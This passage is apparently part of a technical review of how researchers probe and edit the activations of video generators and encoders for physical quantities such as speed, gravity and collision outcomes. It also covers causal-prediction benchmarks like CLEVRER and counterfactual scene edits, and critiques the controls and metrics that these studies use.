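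### Speed, momentum and gravity

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (*Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, 2026) probed for quantities set in a physics simulator rather than for plausibility. They rendered 200 clips of each of three situations: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball thrown through the air under gravity of varying strength. They added noise to the clips' latents and ran them, along with the clean first frame, through three image-to-video generators: Wan 2.1 (14 billion weights), CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They tested each probe only on clips that had contributed no frames to its training.

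As a baseline, the researchers trained similar probes on the network's input, which is the noised latent together with the latent of the first frame. Both sets of probes used only the tokens in a small disk around each object. The table shows R² when noise and signal are equally strong, with the activation score (averaged over ten blocks) first and the input score second.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
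|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of rolling ball | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| Its direction (left–right part) | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Total momentum in collision | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Angle between colliding balls' paths | 0.54 / −0.05 | 0.33 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| Launch angle of thrown ball | 0.95 / 0.26 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.83 / 0.18 |
| Strength of gravity | 0.92 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.30 |

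The R² of 0.98 for speed is less impressive because the baseline, a linear probe on Wan's input, already gets 0.84. The gravity score is better evidence that the network computes something, because the baseline there is low and no single frame shows how fast a ball is accelerating.

When the researchers averaged over all tokens, as Esmati and colleagues did, instead of using the small disk, R² for gravity in Wan fell from 0.92 to 0.13. The ball takes up only 1–2% of the tokens, so the rest of the picture dominates the average. A low score from a probe on tokens averaged this way is therefore weak evidence that a generator lacks information about one small object.

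The disk can also leak information about the movement to the probes, because it follows the ball's true path, which the simulator supplies. If activations contain some information about a token's position in the picture, the choice of tokens alone reveals part of the movement. Kneifl and colleagues tested for this with a second disk that moved like the ball but on the opposite side of the picture. Probes on that disk could still read some information about direction, though much less than probes on the ball. The choice of tokens therefore does leak some information, but too little to explain the main results at this noise level.

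It could matter more at the highest noise level, where the noise has 10,000 times the power of the signal. The input baseline was at chance there, but probes on the activations recovered the rolling ball's movement. Kneifl and colleagues take this as a sign that the network builds up physical information during denoising. Some of the signal may survive in the input, spread too thinly for a linear probe to detect. But a trace of position in the tokens would produce the same pattern, because it would be present in the activations but not in the latent. The mirrored disk would be the natural control, but the published comparison doesn't include it at that noise level.

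A further experiment used the disk at a single moment. A latent frame covers only four or eight frames of video, and a probe could read almost nothing about gravity from one clean latent frame (R² of 0.07 to 0.12). A probe on the activations at one such moment reached an R² of 0.41 to 0.81. The ball's position at one instant doesn't reveal its acceleration, so a leak through the disk can hardly explain the higher score. Attention must have brought information from other parts of the clip to the tokens on the ball.

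In the collision clips, tokens from before the impact also contained information about a ball's speed afterwards. In Wan, R² for these tokens was 80% of its value for tokens from after the impact. The network processes the whole clip at once, so the earlier tokens can take in information from the later ones. This result therefore isn't evidence that the network predicted the outcome, though Kneifl and colleagues call it "anticipation".

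Kneifl and colleagues also tested the probes in new scenes, with a different floor, a can instead of a ball, a new camera angle or five balls instead of two. Applied unchanged, the probes often failed, and 26 of 57 scores were below zero. But their outputs still rose and fell with the true values, with a median correlation of 0.90. The team therefore used ten clips from each new scene to adjust the scale and offset of the output, without changing the probe's weights. The median R² was then 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX-1.5, compared with 0.98 for both in the original scenes. For Open-Sora it was only 0.30, down from 0.84. Open-Sora's good scores in the table evidently depended much more on the particular scene than the other two models' scores did.

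### Turning a ball to the right

Kneifl and colleagues tested whether the generators use this information by trying to change the direction in which a ball rolls. They chose starting noises from which the generator makes the ball roll left. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they pushed the activations of one block towards those that a probe associated with rolling right. The table shows how often the ball then rolled right.

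| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to the right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| No push, but a prompt asking for "right" | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push in the opposite direction | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora, the push clearly did more than the prompt. For Wan the difference is 15 points, and with the 52 starting noises that the paper reports, its standard error is about 9 points. (The number of starting noises may have varied, because one flip in 52 is 1.9%, not 1.7%.)

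The push in the opposite direction is a weaker control than it appears. It never made a ball roll right, but only a third of the Open-Sora clips still counted as rolling left afterwards, and the rest had no clear sideways direction. Pushes of the same strength in random directions would show how often disturbance alone makes the ball reverse.

The successful push also came from a different kind of probe than the accurate ones in the previous table. This probe has a separate list of numbers for every token, so it may specify where ball-like activations should appear at each moment. When the researchers used a single list for all tokens, like the weights of their accurate probes, the ball didn't turn until the video began to degrade. I think the activations in these blocks help to determine where the ball goes. We don't yet know whether the generators use the numbers that the accurate probes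 read, for direction or for gravity.

### Is LTX-Video better or worse than the encoders?

Esmati and colleagues found more physical information in LTX-Video than in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, while Punzo and colleagues ranked it last of six networks with attentive probes. The two studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the result:

| | Punzo and colleagues | Esmati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
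| LTX-Video version | mainly 13 billion weights, distilled | 2 billion weights |
| Input | 16 frames | 97 frames |
| Latents | ten noise levels, no reversal described | reversed in 100 steps |
| Probes | linear, multilayer, attentive | linear |
| Clips | IntPhys 2, Minimal Video Pairs | IntPhys, InfLevel, IntPhys 2 |
| Counted as correct | whole scene or pair | single clip |
| Blocks reported | best of four | average of all in the main comparison |
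| Matched clips kept in one split | yes | not stated |
| Untrained generator tested | none reported | none reported |

The results conflict much less when the probes are the same. With linear probes, Punzo and colleagues also found that LTX-Video matched the best encoder on IntPhys 2 and beat every encoder on the minimal pairs, more than half of which come from InfLevel. LTX-Video fell behind only with the more powerful probes, which Esmati and colleagues did not use.

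The two studies' results on the same clips are also closer than their headline findings suggest. On IntPhys 2, Esmati and colleagues report between roughly 55% and 68% for every network, with the generators about level with the encoders. Punzo and colleagues' attentive probe on LTX-Video labeled 64% of single clips correctly, which is within that range. The encoders did better in Punzo and colleagues' study, at 73% to 83%. It remains unclear why an attentive probe gains so much from an encoder's tokens and so little from LTX-Video's.

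The number of frames may partly explain this. LTX-Video compresses time by a factor of eight, so 97 frames become 13 latent frames, but 16 frames become only two or three. V-JEPA and VideoMAE turn the same 16 frames into eight time steps. An attentive probe gets its advantage from comparing tokens across time, so two or three latent frames give it little to compare. The model version could also matter, because distillation, which retrains a generator to finish in fewer denoising steps, may change what its activations contain. Running the 2-billion-parameter version on 97 frames of each IntPhys 2 clip, with both kinds of latent and both kinds of probe, would settle most of these questions.

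A separate worry is that Esmati and colleagues split "scene-level features" at random, with 60% for training and 40% for testing. Elsewhere they mention "180 plausible scenes", which suggests that a "scene" is a single clip, since a matched set always includes impossible clips too. If so, many matched clips probably ended up on opposite sides of the split, which can either raise or lower the scores. Clips from different sets can also share objects and backgrounds, and the paper gives too little detail to tell whether the split raised or lowered the scores overall.

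Tang and colleagues and Kneifl and colleagues also don't report results from an untrained generator. All of these studies except Punzo and colleagues' compare activations with a latent, but a latent hasn't been through any attention layers, and even random layers can make information easier for a linear probe to read. An untrained network can't meaningfully run a clip backwards, because its velocities don't lead to noise. One could instead take noisy latents from the trained generator's reverse path, or make them by adding noise as the Tang and Kneifl studies did, and pass them through a copy of the network with random weights. If gravity were nearly as readable in that copy as in the trained network, training on video would explain little of the high scores.

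## Changing activations to test what the network uses

A probe can read a quantity perfectly from a network that never uses it. Suppose that a network predicts how far a ball will roll in the next second, and that in all its training videos red balls roll at 1 metre per second and blue balls at 3. At one layer, a feature h₁ carries speed (−1 for slow, +1 for fast) and another, h₂, carries colour (−1 for red, +1 for blue). The later layers compute

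distance = 2 + 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂

In the table, deleting a feature means setting it to its average, which is 0.

| Ball | h₁ | h₂ | Probe's speed (2 + h₁) | Predicted distance | Speed deleted | Colour deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, slow | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue, fast | +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Red, fast | +1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue, slow | −1 | +1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

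The probe is right about all four balls, but deleting speed from the activations changes none of the network's predictions. Deleting colour makes the network predict 2 metres every time. Training contains only the first two kinds of ball, and the network makes no errors on those, so its accuracy there doesn't reveal that it ignores speed. A scene intervention does, because a fast ball painted red rolls 3 metres and the network predicts 1.

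*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) reports a similar result in networks that predict moves in the board game Othello. Players normally flip each other's tokens from one colour to the other. In a version without flipping, each square only ever holds one colour, so a network can predict the legal moves without representing colour separately. Linear probes read the board perfectly, even from an untrained network. But when the researchers edited the activations to change one token's colour, the predicted moves hardly changed. Under the normal rules, the same kinds of edit moved the predictions most of the way to those for the new board. The comparison is limited because no game without flipping could produce the edited board, so the network had no chance to learn what should follow from it.

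### Deleting, swapping and steering

In the toy network, anyone can see that speed has a weight of zero. In a real network, dozens of layers may lie between a feature and the output, so researchers edit the activations and let the remaining layers run. To delete a direction, they compute

h′ = h − (u·(h − μ)) u

where h is the list of activations, μ is its average over many clips, and u is an arrow of length one. This sets the component along u to its average and leaves everything at right angles to u alone.

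| Edit | What the researcher does | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes one direction | The network needed something along it |
| Repeated deletion | Removes a probe's direction, trains a new probe, and continues until probes fail | The network needed something among the removed directions |
| Swap | Copies part of the activations from another input | The copied part is sufficient to change the output |
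| Steering | Pushes the activations towards a chosen value | The push is sufficient to change the output |

In amnesic probing, researchers delete a quantity repeatedly, because a probe may be able to read it in several places, and then measure the effect on the network's behaviour. This can go wrong in the toy network if they train the probes only on slow red balls and fast blue ones. After the first round deletes h₁, a new probe reads speed from h₂, which encodes colour, because colour predicts speed in those clips. The second round deletes colour, the output changes, and the researchers wrongly conclude that the network used speed. Training the probes on all four combinations of speed and colour prevents this.

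Steering activations along a direction may produce the right output through a computation that the network never uses on ordinary clips. Success therefore shows that the change is sufficient to produce the output, but not that the network normally relies on that direction.

A swap uses activations from a real clip. To test direction of motion with a ball that rolls left or right, a researcher could proceed as follows:

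1. Render two clips that differ only in the ball's direction, with the ball at the same point in the last visible frame.
2. Run the network on the clip with the ball rolling right and save the activations at one layer, for example layer 8.
3. Run it on the other clip and record what it predicts will happen next.
4. Run that second clip again, but at layer 8 replace the activations of the tokens around the ball with the saved ones. Let the later layers run as usual.
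5. Measure the ball's velocity in the new prediction. With a generator, this means tracking the ball in the finished video. With an encoder and predictor, it means checking which of the two true continuations has features closer to the predicted ones.
6. Compute how far the edit moved the result:

R = (v_edited − v_left) / (v_right − v_left)

If the ball's velocity is −1 in the left clip, +1 in the right clip and +0.6 after the edit, R is 1.6/2 = 0.8. For a generator, the researcher also has to use the same starting noise in every run and repeat the swap at each denoising step.

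Replacing all the activations at layer 8 would give R = 1 automatically, because nothing from the left clip would remain, so only a partial swap is informative. If swapping just the tokens around the ball gave R = 0.8, those tokens would be nearly sufficient to set its direction. To test whether they are also necessary, one would paste the same tokens from the left clip into the clip where the ball rolls right. If the ball still rolled right, other tokens would have to carry its direction too.

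### A red mass that should move fast

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, built a real version of the toy case. They trained video generators with 488 million weights on 2,048 clips of a coloured mass bouncing sideways on a spring. Red masses took roughly 2 to 3 seconds per cycle and blue masses about 1 second. The generator received the start of a clip and produced the next 64 frames, and a tracking program measured the mass's frequency in the finished video. In the main experiments, only the last eight frames (0.4 seconds) before the generated part showed any motion.

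The researchers then gave the generators clips of fast red masses and slow blue ones, in which colour and motion conflicted. Across three separately trained generators, the new video followed the colour instead of the motion for 67 of 192 clips. When they recoloured the mass purple in those 67 clips and changed nothing else, 50 of the new videos matched the frequency of the observed motion. Unlike the toy network, these generators use speed, but a strong colour cue can override it.

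To edit the activations, Wang and colleagues paired each failure with a clip of the same motion in the usual colour, which the generator had continued correctly. They subtracted the failed run's activations from the successful run's and added the difference to the failed run, only at the tokens of the observed frames. They counted an edit as successful if R, computed from frequencies, was between 0.75 and 1.25, and 92.4% of edits on held-out clips succeeded.

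Reducing each difference to four numbers, the strengths of four fixed patterns, worked almost as well, giving 87.8%. The researchers then predicted these numbers from the mass's final position and velocity and a request for "fast" or "slow", without using the successful run, which gave 85.9%. Adjusting the edit to each clip worked better than using the same edit for all of them. In 15 generators, the predicted edits succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 58.2% for adding the same average difference to every clip.

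Wang and colleagues conclude that the correct motion remained available inside the generator and that the edit made it control the output. A simpler possibility is that the generator produces fast motion because its activations now encode a blue mass. The two clips in a pair show the same motion and differ only in colour, so the full edit replaces the activations for a red mass with those for a blue one, and the edited videos did shift towards blue. The link between the edit and the mass's position and velocity doesn't rule this out, because the coloured pixels move with the mass.

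The measure of success is also loose. If a failed video oscillates at 2.6 radians per second and its partner at 5.8, an R between 0.75 and 1.25 covers everything from 5.0 to 6.6, which includes the whole range of fast training clips (5.2 to 6.4). An edit that switched the generator to a typical fast motion would therefore count as a success even if it didn't use the motion in the clip.

The purple masses are therefore the better evidence that the generators could extract speed from those eight frames. To show with an edit that the generators use speed, one could swap activations between two clips with the same colour but different speeds, so that colour could not explain a change in the output.

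The researchers repeated the work with a pendulum and with falling objects. With falling objects, colour distorted the strength of gravity only slightly and did not switch it to the other range. An edit computed from a requested value of gravity brought 61 of 64 videos to within 0.002 of the correct value, where each range was 0.022 wide. This is more precise than switching between two typical motions, although these edits also changed the object's colour.

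### Why the edit stops working

The same edit worked in early layers and failed in later ones, with a sharp boundary between them. The last block after which at least three quarters of the edits succeeded in both directions was block 3 in one generator, block 6 in another and block 4 in the third, out of 30 blocks numbered from 0. Wang and colleagues call a generator "committed" to a motion once a given edit no longer changes it.

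Commitment in this sense depends on which tokens the edit changes. Here it changes only the tokens of observed frames, and attention copies information from those into the tokens of future frames. Once the future tokens contain the information needed for the prediction, editing the observed tokens no longer changes the prediction.

To trace the copying, the researchers started from successfully edited runs and restored some of the original attention inputs. Restoring the queries made no difference. Restoring both the keys and the values of the observed frames lowered R by 0.93, which removed nearly the whole effect. The edit therefore depended on the changed keys and values, as expected if the future tokens use them to read the observed frames.

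A stronger edit could still change the video after the boundary. In one generator, Wang and colleagues amplified the edit's effect on the values of a single attention head in block 9. At eight times the original strength, 27 of 48 failures switched to the correct range of motion. Without amplification, the signal was still present at that depth but too weak to affect the outcome.

The last block where edits worked also depended on how much motion the network saw and how it was trained. With 65 frames of visible motion instead of eight, edits towards fast motion worked up to blocks 16, 8 and 10, rather than 3, 6 and 6. The researchers also adapted Wan, a pretrained generator with 1.3 billion weights, to the spring videos. When they trained it directly on the red and blue clips, it followed the motion in 9.4% of cases where colour and motion conflicted. When they first trained it on grey masses,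 so that colour gave no information, it did so in 80.5%, and edits worked about two blocks deeper.

The depth at which edits stopped working early in training also helped predict which errors would disappear. Errors that further training corrected responded to edits at 3.8 more of the 31 tested points than errors that persisted (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the size of each error, so the depth seems to measure something about how close the network is to reversing its answer on a clip.

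Edits even transferred between the three spring generators, although the generators differed in how often they followed the observed motion, from about 51% to 73% of the time across all the colours tested. After the researchers rotated and rescaled the four numbers to fit the receiving generator, the transferred edits moved the frequency nearly all the way, with an R of 0.94 to 0.99 in all six directions. The generators evidently encode the difference between the two kinds of clip in a similar way. But they all trained on the same pairing of colour and speed, so the transfer doesn't show whether they share a representation of motion or of colour.

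### Steering VideoMAE with a single vector

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of their edits in finished videos. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) instead measured success inside the network, and most of the paper's results follow from that choice.

Alam trained linear probes on the activations of a small 12-layer VideoMAE to separate possible from impossible IntPhys clips. The best probe, at layer 5, was 70.1% accurate. Alam scaled this probe's weight vector to length one to get a "concept activation vector", added α times that vector to every token at layer 5, and applied the same probe to the result. With α = 5, the probe's probability of "impossible" rose to 1.0 for the test clips, and with α = −5 it fell to about 0.

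The probe works on the average f of all tokens, so the edit changes its weighted sum to

w·(f + αv) + b = w·f + b + α‖w‖

The added term is the same for every clip and grows with α. A large enough α will therefore make this probe output "impossible" whatever the clip shows, even with activations from an untrained network. Pushing toward "impossible" changed 25% of the outputs and pushing toward "possible" changed 75%, but only because the probe already classified about 75% of the clips as impossible, although only half were.

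Alam also added the vector at each of the 12 layers in turn. Additions at layers 6 to 11 changed none of the answers. They could not have, because the judging probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before those layers. The unchanged answers are therefore not evidence for Alam's conclusion that the physical information is localized at layer 5 and earlier.

A random vector of the same length would not be an adequate control. The probe responds only to movement along its own weights, and a random vector in 768 dimensions has a very small component in that direction, so the random edit would barely change the probe's output even if the network used neither vector. The effect has to be measured on something other than the probe that supplied the vector. VideoMAE has a decoder that reconstructs hidden pixels, and Alam suggests connecting the edit to it in future work. If the edited network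 then filled in a hidden region with an object that vanished or jumped, the edit would have changed more than a probe's answer.

This result is compatible with the finding that steering V-JEPA 2 takes dozens of dimensions. That experiment set a ball's direction to a chosen angle and checked it with a separate probe. Alam changed a yes-or-no judgment and measured the change with the same probe that supplied the vector, so a single vector is guaranteed to work.

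Alam also reports that repeated deletion brought the plausibility probes close to chance after two or three rounds, while *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* reports about 20 features for plausibility in V-JEPA 2. These numbers are hard to compare. A probe that starts at 70% is only 20 points above chance, and Alam had just 216 training clips, so a few rounds may delete everything that such weak probes could find.

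The four numbers in the spring experiments don't settle the question either. Each number controls a pattern that spans all the tokens of the observed frames, with different values in different places, whereas Alam added the same vector to every token. The "four dimensions" in the spring experiments and the "one dimension" in Alam's therefore describe very different amounts of detail.

### When the probe moves and the prediction does not

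An edit can also make a probe give exactly the intended reading without changing the network's output. Brodjian and colleagues showed this with Rayworld, a simulated world in which two discs drift across a flat area. An observer sees each moment as a single row of 128 pixels. They trained a transformer with about 25 million weights to predict the next row, then tried to move one disc to a new place by editing the transformer's activations.

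Linear probes read the discs' positions and velocities with an R² of 0.87. The researchers made the smallest edit that made the probe output exactly the new position, but the disc did not move in the predicted row. Following the gradients of a multilayer probe also failed. So did pushing the activations along the directions in which they actually change when a disc moves, a method that avoids the problem Haufe and colleagues found with probe weights.

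A swap succeeded. The researchers ran the network on a history in which the disc had been on the new path all along, saved the activations for the latest frame, and pasted them into the original run. They scored the result on the pixels that should change:

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

Here d_old is the distance from the edited prediction to the row the simulator would draw without the move, and d_new is the distance to the row with the disc moved. The score runs from −1 for no change to +1 for a perfect edit. It was −0.93 without an edit, +0.91 with the swap, and −0.10 with the best setting of the linear-probe edit.

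The network could therefore produce the moved disc from edited activations, but a researcher who had tried only steering might have concluded that it could not. A failed steering edit is weak evidence that a network ignores a quantity, because the probe may have found a direction that only correlates with that quantity.

Successful edits also need careful interpretation, because they don't prove that the network represents the quantities used to compute them. Brodjian and colleagues also trained a small network to turn the discs' true positions and velocities into activations, and wrote its output into the transformer. This edit scored +0.59. It worked best in layers where the activations already contained a rough draft of the next row of pixels, and the researchers conclude that it succeeds by writing such a draft. The edit was enough to move the disc, but the transformer may never form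 the two-dimensional positions that the small network was given.

The training task seems to affect how well probes can be used to steer the network. In a coarser version of Rayworld with eight pixels per row, the researchers made the transformer process each frame before it received the viewpoint for the next one, so it could no longer prepare a single row of pixels and needed information that would work for any viewpoint. The linear probe's steering score rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the researchers let the transformer reread the earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint.

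### Strong edits, general damage and backups

Large edits can push activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle. In the spring generator that responded to an eightfold push, a sixteenfold push produced videos in which the mass still moved smoothly, but mostly at frequencies outside both training ranges. A researcher who tested only the stronger push might have concluded that this attention head played no part in producing the correct motion. Testing several strengths helps prevent that mistake, and so does comparing the edited activations with the spread of values in ordinary clips.

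Researchers should also check that an edit's effect depends on its content and not just its size. In the spring generator, the videos recovered more when the activations moved further towards those of the successful runs. After Wang and colleagues controlled for this, the overall size of the change had almost no correlation with recovery (−0.006). When researchers measure the effect in the network's output, it is also useful to compare the edit with edits of equal size in random directions.

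Even swapping tokens between two ordinary clips can create an unusual combination, for example if half of the tokens encode a red mass and the other half a blue one. Swapping the same tokens between two clips in which the ball rolls left would show how much disturbance the swap itself causes. If the ball often changed direction in that test too, the result of the swap between left and right would be much weaker evidence.

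If deleting a "support" direction makes a network worse at predicting falls, the edit may have damaged the network generally rather than removed one specific ability. Adding noise to a generator's early blocks raised the same concern. One check is to measure an unrelated ability. Another is to delete the same number of random directions with a similar spread of activations and see whether the predictions of falls suffer as much.

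An edit that damages the prediction can look like successful steering. Suppose a pixel in Rayworld should change from 0.8 to 0, but an edit blurs the prediction to 0.4. The prediction is equally far from both values, so the Edit Index is 0. That is a large rise from −0.93, even though the prediction shows no sign of a disc in the new place. Brodjian and colleagues therefore also report how much closer the edit brought the whole output to the correct one, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for a perfect match. Steering in Rayworld had an Edit Index of −0.10 but scored only 0.04 on this second measure.

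In one simplified version of Othello, the researchers changed two tokens to make a board that no game could reach. The predictions for the affected squares moved well towards the target, with an Edit Index of +0.65, but the second score, which measures improvement across the whole output, was only 0.08 because the edit made the predictions elsewhere worse. For boards that a game could reach, the Edit Index was +0.88 and the second score was 0.78.

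Backup pathways produce the opposite error, in which a feature the network uses appears irrelevant. Suppose two features, a and b, are both 1 when a ball is fast and 0 when it is slow, and the output is max(a, b). For a fast ball, deleting either feature by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1. Deleting both changes it to 0. For this reason, Kowal and colleagues removed concepts in large random sets.

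The attention experiment on the spring generators shows why joint tests matter. Values can affect the video even though restoring only the original values lowered R by a median of just 0.003. The 95% interval reached a loss of 0.46, and in one generator, amplifying the values of a single head was enough to change the video. The effect seems to depend on keys and values to different degrees in different generators, and restoring both together removed it in every case.

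A transformer can undo an edit by rereading the original video. After one edit in Rayworld, the disc appeared in its new place in the next predicted row, with an Edit Index of +0.61. One step later the index was −0.63, because the transformer had reread the unedited frames and returned the disc to its old path. When Brodjian and colleagues rebuilt the earlier frames to agree with the edit, the disc stayed on its new path.

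## Telling causal rules from familiar patterns

An activation edit can show that a network uses A to predict B, but not that A causes B in the world, because a network can predict B from anything that reliably accompanies it. Some training videos contain no information that could distinguish a cause of B from something that only accompanies it.

### Two dominoes and a shaken table

Suppose that every training clip consists of two frames, a few seconds apart, of two dominoes called A and B. Both stand in the first frame. In the second, both have fallen in half of the clips and both still stand in the other half. Perhaps something tips A over in half of the clips, and A knocks B over. Or perhaps someone shakes the table between the two frames in half of the clips, and the shake topples both. Write 1 for a fall and 0 for no fall, and let U be a coin toss:

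knocking: A = U, B = A

shaking: A = U, B = U

| | Knocking | Shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Clips in which both fall | 50% | 50% |
| Clips in which both stand | 50% | 50% |
| B falls after someone removes A | 0% | 50% |
| B falls after someone tips A by hand | 100% | 50% |
| B would have fallen without A, in a clip where both fell | 0% | 100% |

The last row is a counterfactual, a claim about how a particular event would have gone if something had been different. Both dominoes fell in that clip, so under the shaking account the table must have shaken, and B would have fallen even without A.

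The two accounts produce the same clips, so training the same network on each set, with the same starting weights and clip order, would give two identical networks. No probe or activation edit could then reveal which kind of table the clips came from. If one researcher labeled the clips for "A knocked B over" and another for "the table shook", they would mark the same clips "yes", train the same probe and both report 100% accuracy.

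Such a network still makes a prediction when it receives a picture of B alone, and an edit might show that this prediction depends on what the network has computed about A. These clips favour neither account, so that dependence would come from the network's design, its random starting weights or other videos it has seen.

Most people would guess knocking, because they assume that things move when something touches them and that causes come before effects. With a faster camera, those assumptions can be enough to choose between knocking and shaking. If B starts to move only when A lands on it, knocking is much the better explanation, and if both start to wobble together, shaking is. A low frame rate hides this order. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, point out that when two steps of a process fall between observations, a chain (A moves B, which moves C) and a fork (A moves both B and C)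 produce the same data. They trained a network to recover the direct links in a simulated ring of six objects. It scored 0.999 (1 is perfect) with one step between observations, 0.549 with two and 0.337 with four. Its prediction error hardly changed, so the usual measure of training success did not reveal the drop.

A scene intervention needs fewer assumptions. If someone removes A and B falls anyway, knocking can't be the only cause of B's falls. If B stays up in five such clips, that result had a probability of only 1/32 under the shaking account. Watching other people intervene also works, as long as their choices are unrelated to the hidden cause. If they remove A only when nobody is shaking the table, B will never fall without A, even if shaking is the only cause of its falls. Internet footage often shows people moving, removing and pushing things, so a video network's training data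 may include many useful interventions, but nobody has randomized them.

### Questions about collisions

Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*, were among the first to test causal prediction on video at scale. Their 20,000 computer-drawn clips show cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a table for five seconds. Besides descriptive questions, such as how many metal objects are moving at the end, they ask three kinds of causal question:

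- Explanatory: which objects or events are responsible for a given collision?
- Predictive: what will happen next? The simulation runs for two more seconds that the network never sees.
- Counterfactual: what would happen without a certain object?

The causal questions are multiple choice, and each option can be right or wrong independently of the others. A network gets credit for a question only if it judges every option correctly. These are the scores per question from 2019, in percent:

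| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| Question text only | 34.7 | 13.6 | 23.2 | 3.1 |
| TVQA+ | 72.0 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 4.1 |
| MAC (V+) | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |

TVQA+ and MAC (V+) are neural networks that receive information about individual objects. TVQA+ does well on description and prediction but scores below random guessing on counterfactual questions. It still judges 53.9% of the individual answer options correctly, so it probably tends to give every option in a question the same answer, which is nearly always wrong for at least one of them.

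Yi and colleagues built NS-DR for comparison. It combines a learned simulator of how the objects move with a program that works through the logic of the question. Its training also used object outlines, object attributes and programs for the questions, none of which ordinary footage provides. It still got fewer than half of the counterfactual questions right, which Yi and colleagues attribute to errors that build up when the simulator predicts far ahead.

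A network can answer CLEVRER's explanatory questions by tracking which objects touched, and in what order, without working out what would have happened otherwise. This is because CLEVRER treats one collision as responsible for another if it comes earlier in a chain of collisions that share objects. For example, if a ball brushes a cube on its way to a cylinder it would have hit anyway, the brush counts as responsible for the second collision, even though removing the cube would not have prevented it.

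Networks train on thousands of the counterfactual questions about changes to the scene, along with the correct answers, which give the outcome when an object is gone. A network that does well may have learned this from the answers, so its score is weak evidence of what it could have learned from the videos alone.

### A generated cascade and its altered twin

A video generator doesn't answer questions, so researchers have to compare the footage it makes before and after a change to the scene. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, did this with 50 simulated scenes, such as domino courses, seesaws and boards of pegs with a ball dropping through them. They gave nine openly available generators the first frame of each scene and a text describing the objects and their masses. They then deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, reran the simulator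 to get the true outcome, and had each generator continue the altered scene from the same random seed. The comparison used 225 pairs of scenes, 75 for mass and 50 for each of the other changes.

For each video, a program marks every spot where something moved. Comparing the original scene with the altered one sorts these spots into three groups: P, where there is motion in both versions; S, where the change suppressed motion; and N, where the change caused new motion. With a star for the simulator and a hat for the generator, the two scores are

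Effect = ( |S* ∩ Ŝ| + |N* ∩ N̂| ) / ( |S* ∪ Ŝ| + |N* ∪ N̂| )

Preserve = |P* ∩ P̂| / |P* ∪ P̂|

In the original scene, all ten dominoes in a row fall. If someone moves the fourth one out of line, only the first three fall. With one spot per domino, P* has three spots and S* has seven. A generator that shows all ten falling in both scenes scores 0/7 = 0 on Effect and 3/10 = 0.3 on Preserve.

The table gives the results in percent. The "overlap" column shows how well the generated motion matches the simulator's in the unaltered scenes, ignoring timing. The last column is a simple average of the four Preserve scores.

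| Generator | Overlap | Effect: delete | Move | Size | Mass | Preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-Fun-V1.5 | 14.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 11.9 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 25.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 19.0 |
| HunyuanVideo-I2V | 17.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 16.1 |
| LTX-Video-13B | 18.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 14.8 |
| MAGI-1-4.5B | 12.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| SkyReels-V2-I2V | 19.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 17.1 |
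| Wan2.1-I2V-14B | 20.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 14.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 12.4 |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 27.8 |

None of the Effect scores exceeds 5.5%, and Li and colleagues conclude that these generators don't reliably update the future when the scene changes. In one of their examples, moving a critical domino stops the chain in the simulator before it reaches a fork, but in Wan2.2-I2V-A14B's video most of the dominoes beyond the gap still fall, and the video looks like the one it generated for the original scene. HunyuanVideo made a similar error in two unaltered domino scenes, where dominoes further along began to move before anything had reached them. Both generators' videos fit something like the shaking account, in which dominoes fall because they usually fall in clips of that kind.

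The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* distinguishes coherence in the footage from consistency in the world it shows. A video of a chain of dominoes falling smoothly across a gap is coherent but does not show a consistent world, and a viewer who had not noticed the gap might well find it convincing.

The scores are harder to interpret than the examples, because Effect also depends on whether the generator can put motion in the right place. A ball that rolls one ball-width to the side of the true path earns no credit, even if the generator stops it at the right moment. Preserve has the same weakness. It ranks the nine generators in almost the same order as their overlap in unaltered scenes, with only HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video swapped, so it seems to measure mostly how well each one draws these scenes in general. A useful baseline would be the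 Effect score of a generator's response to a different change in the same scene. If that were also around 4%, the scores in the table would not be evidence that the generators respond to the actual change.

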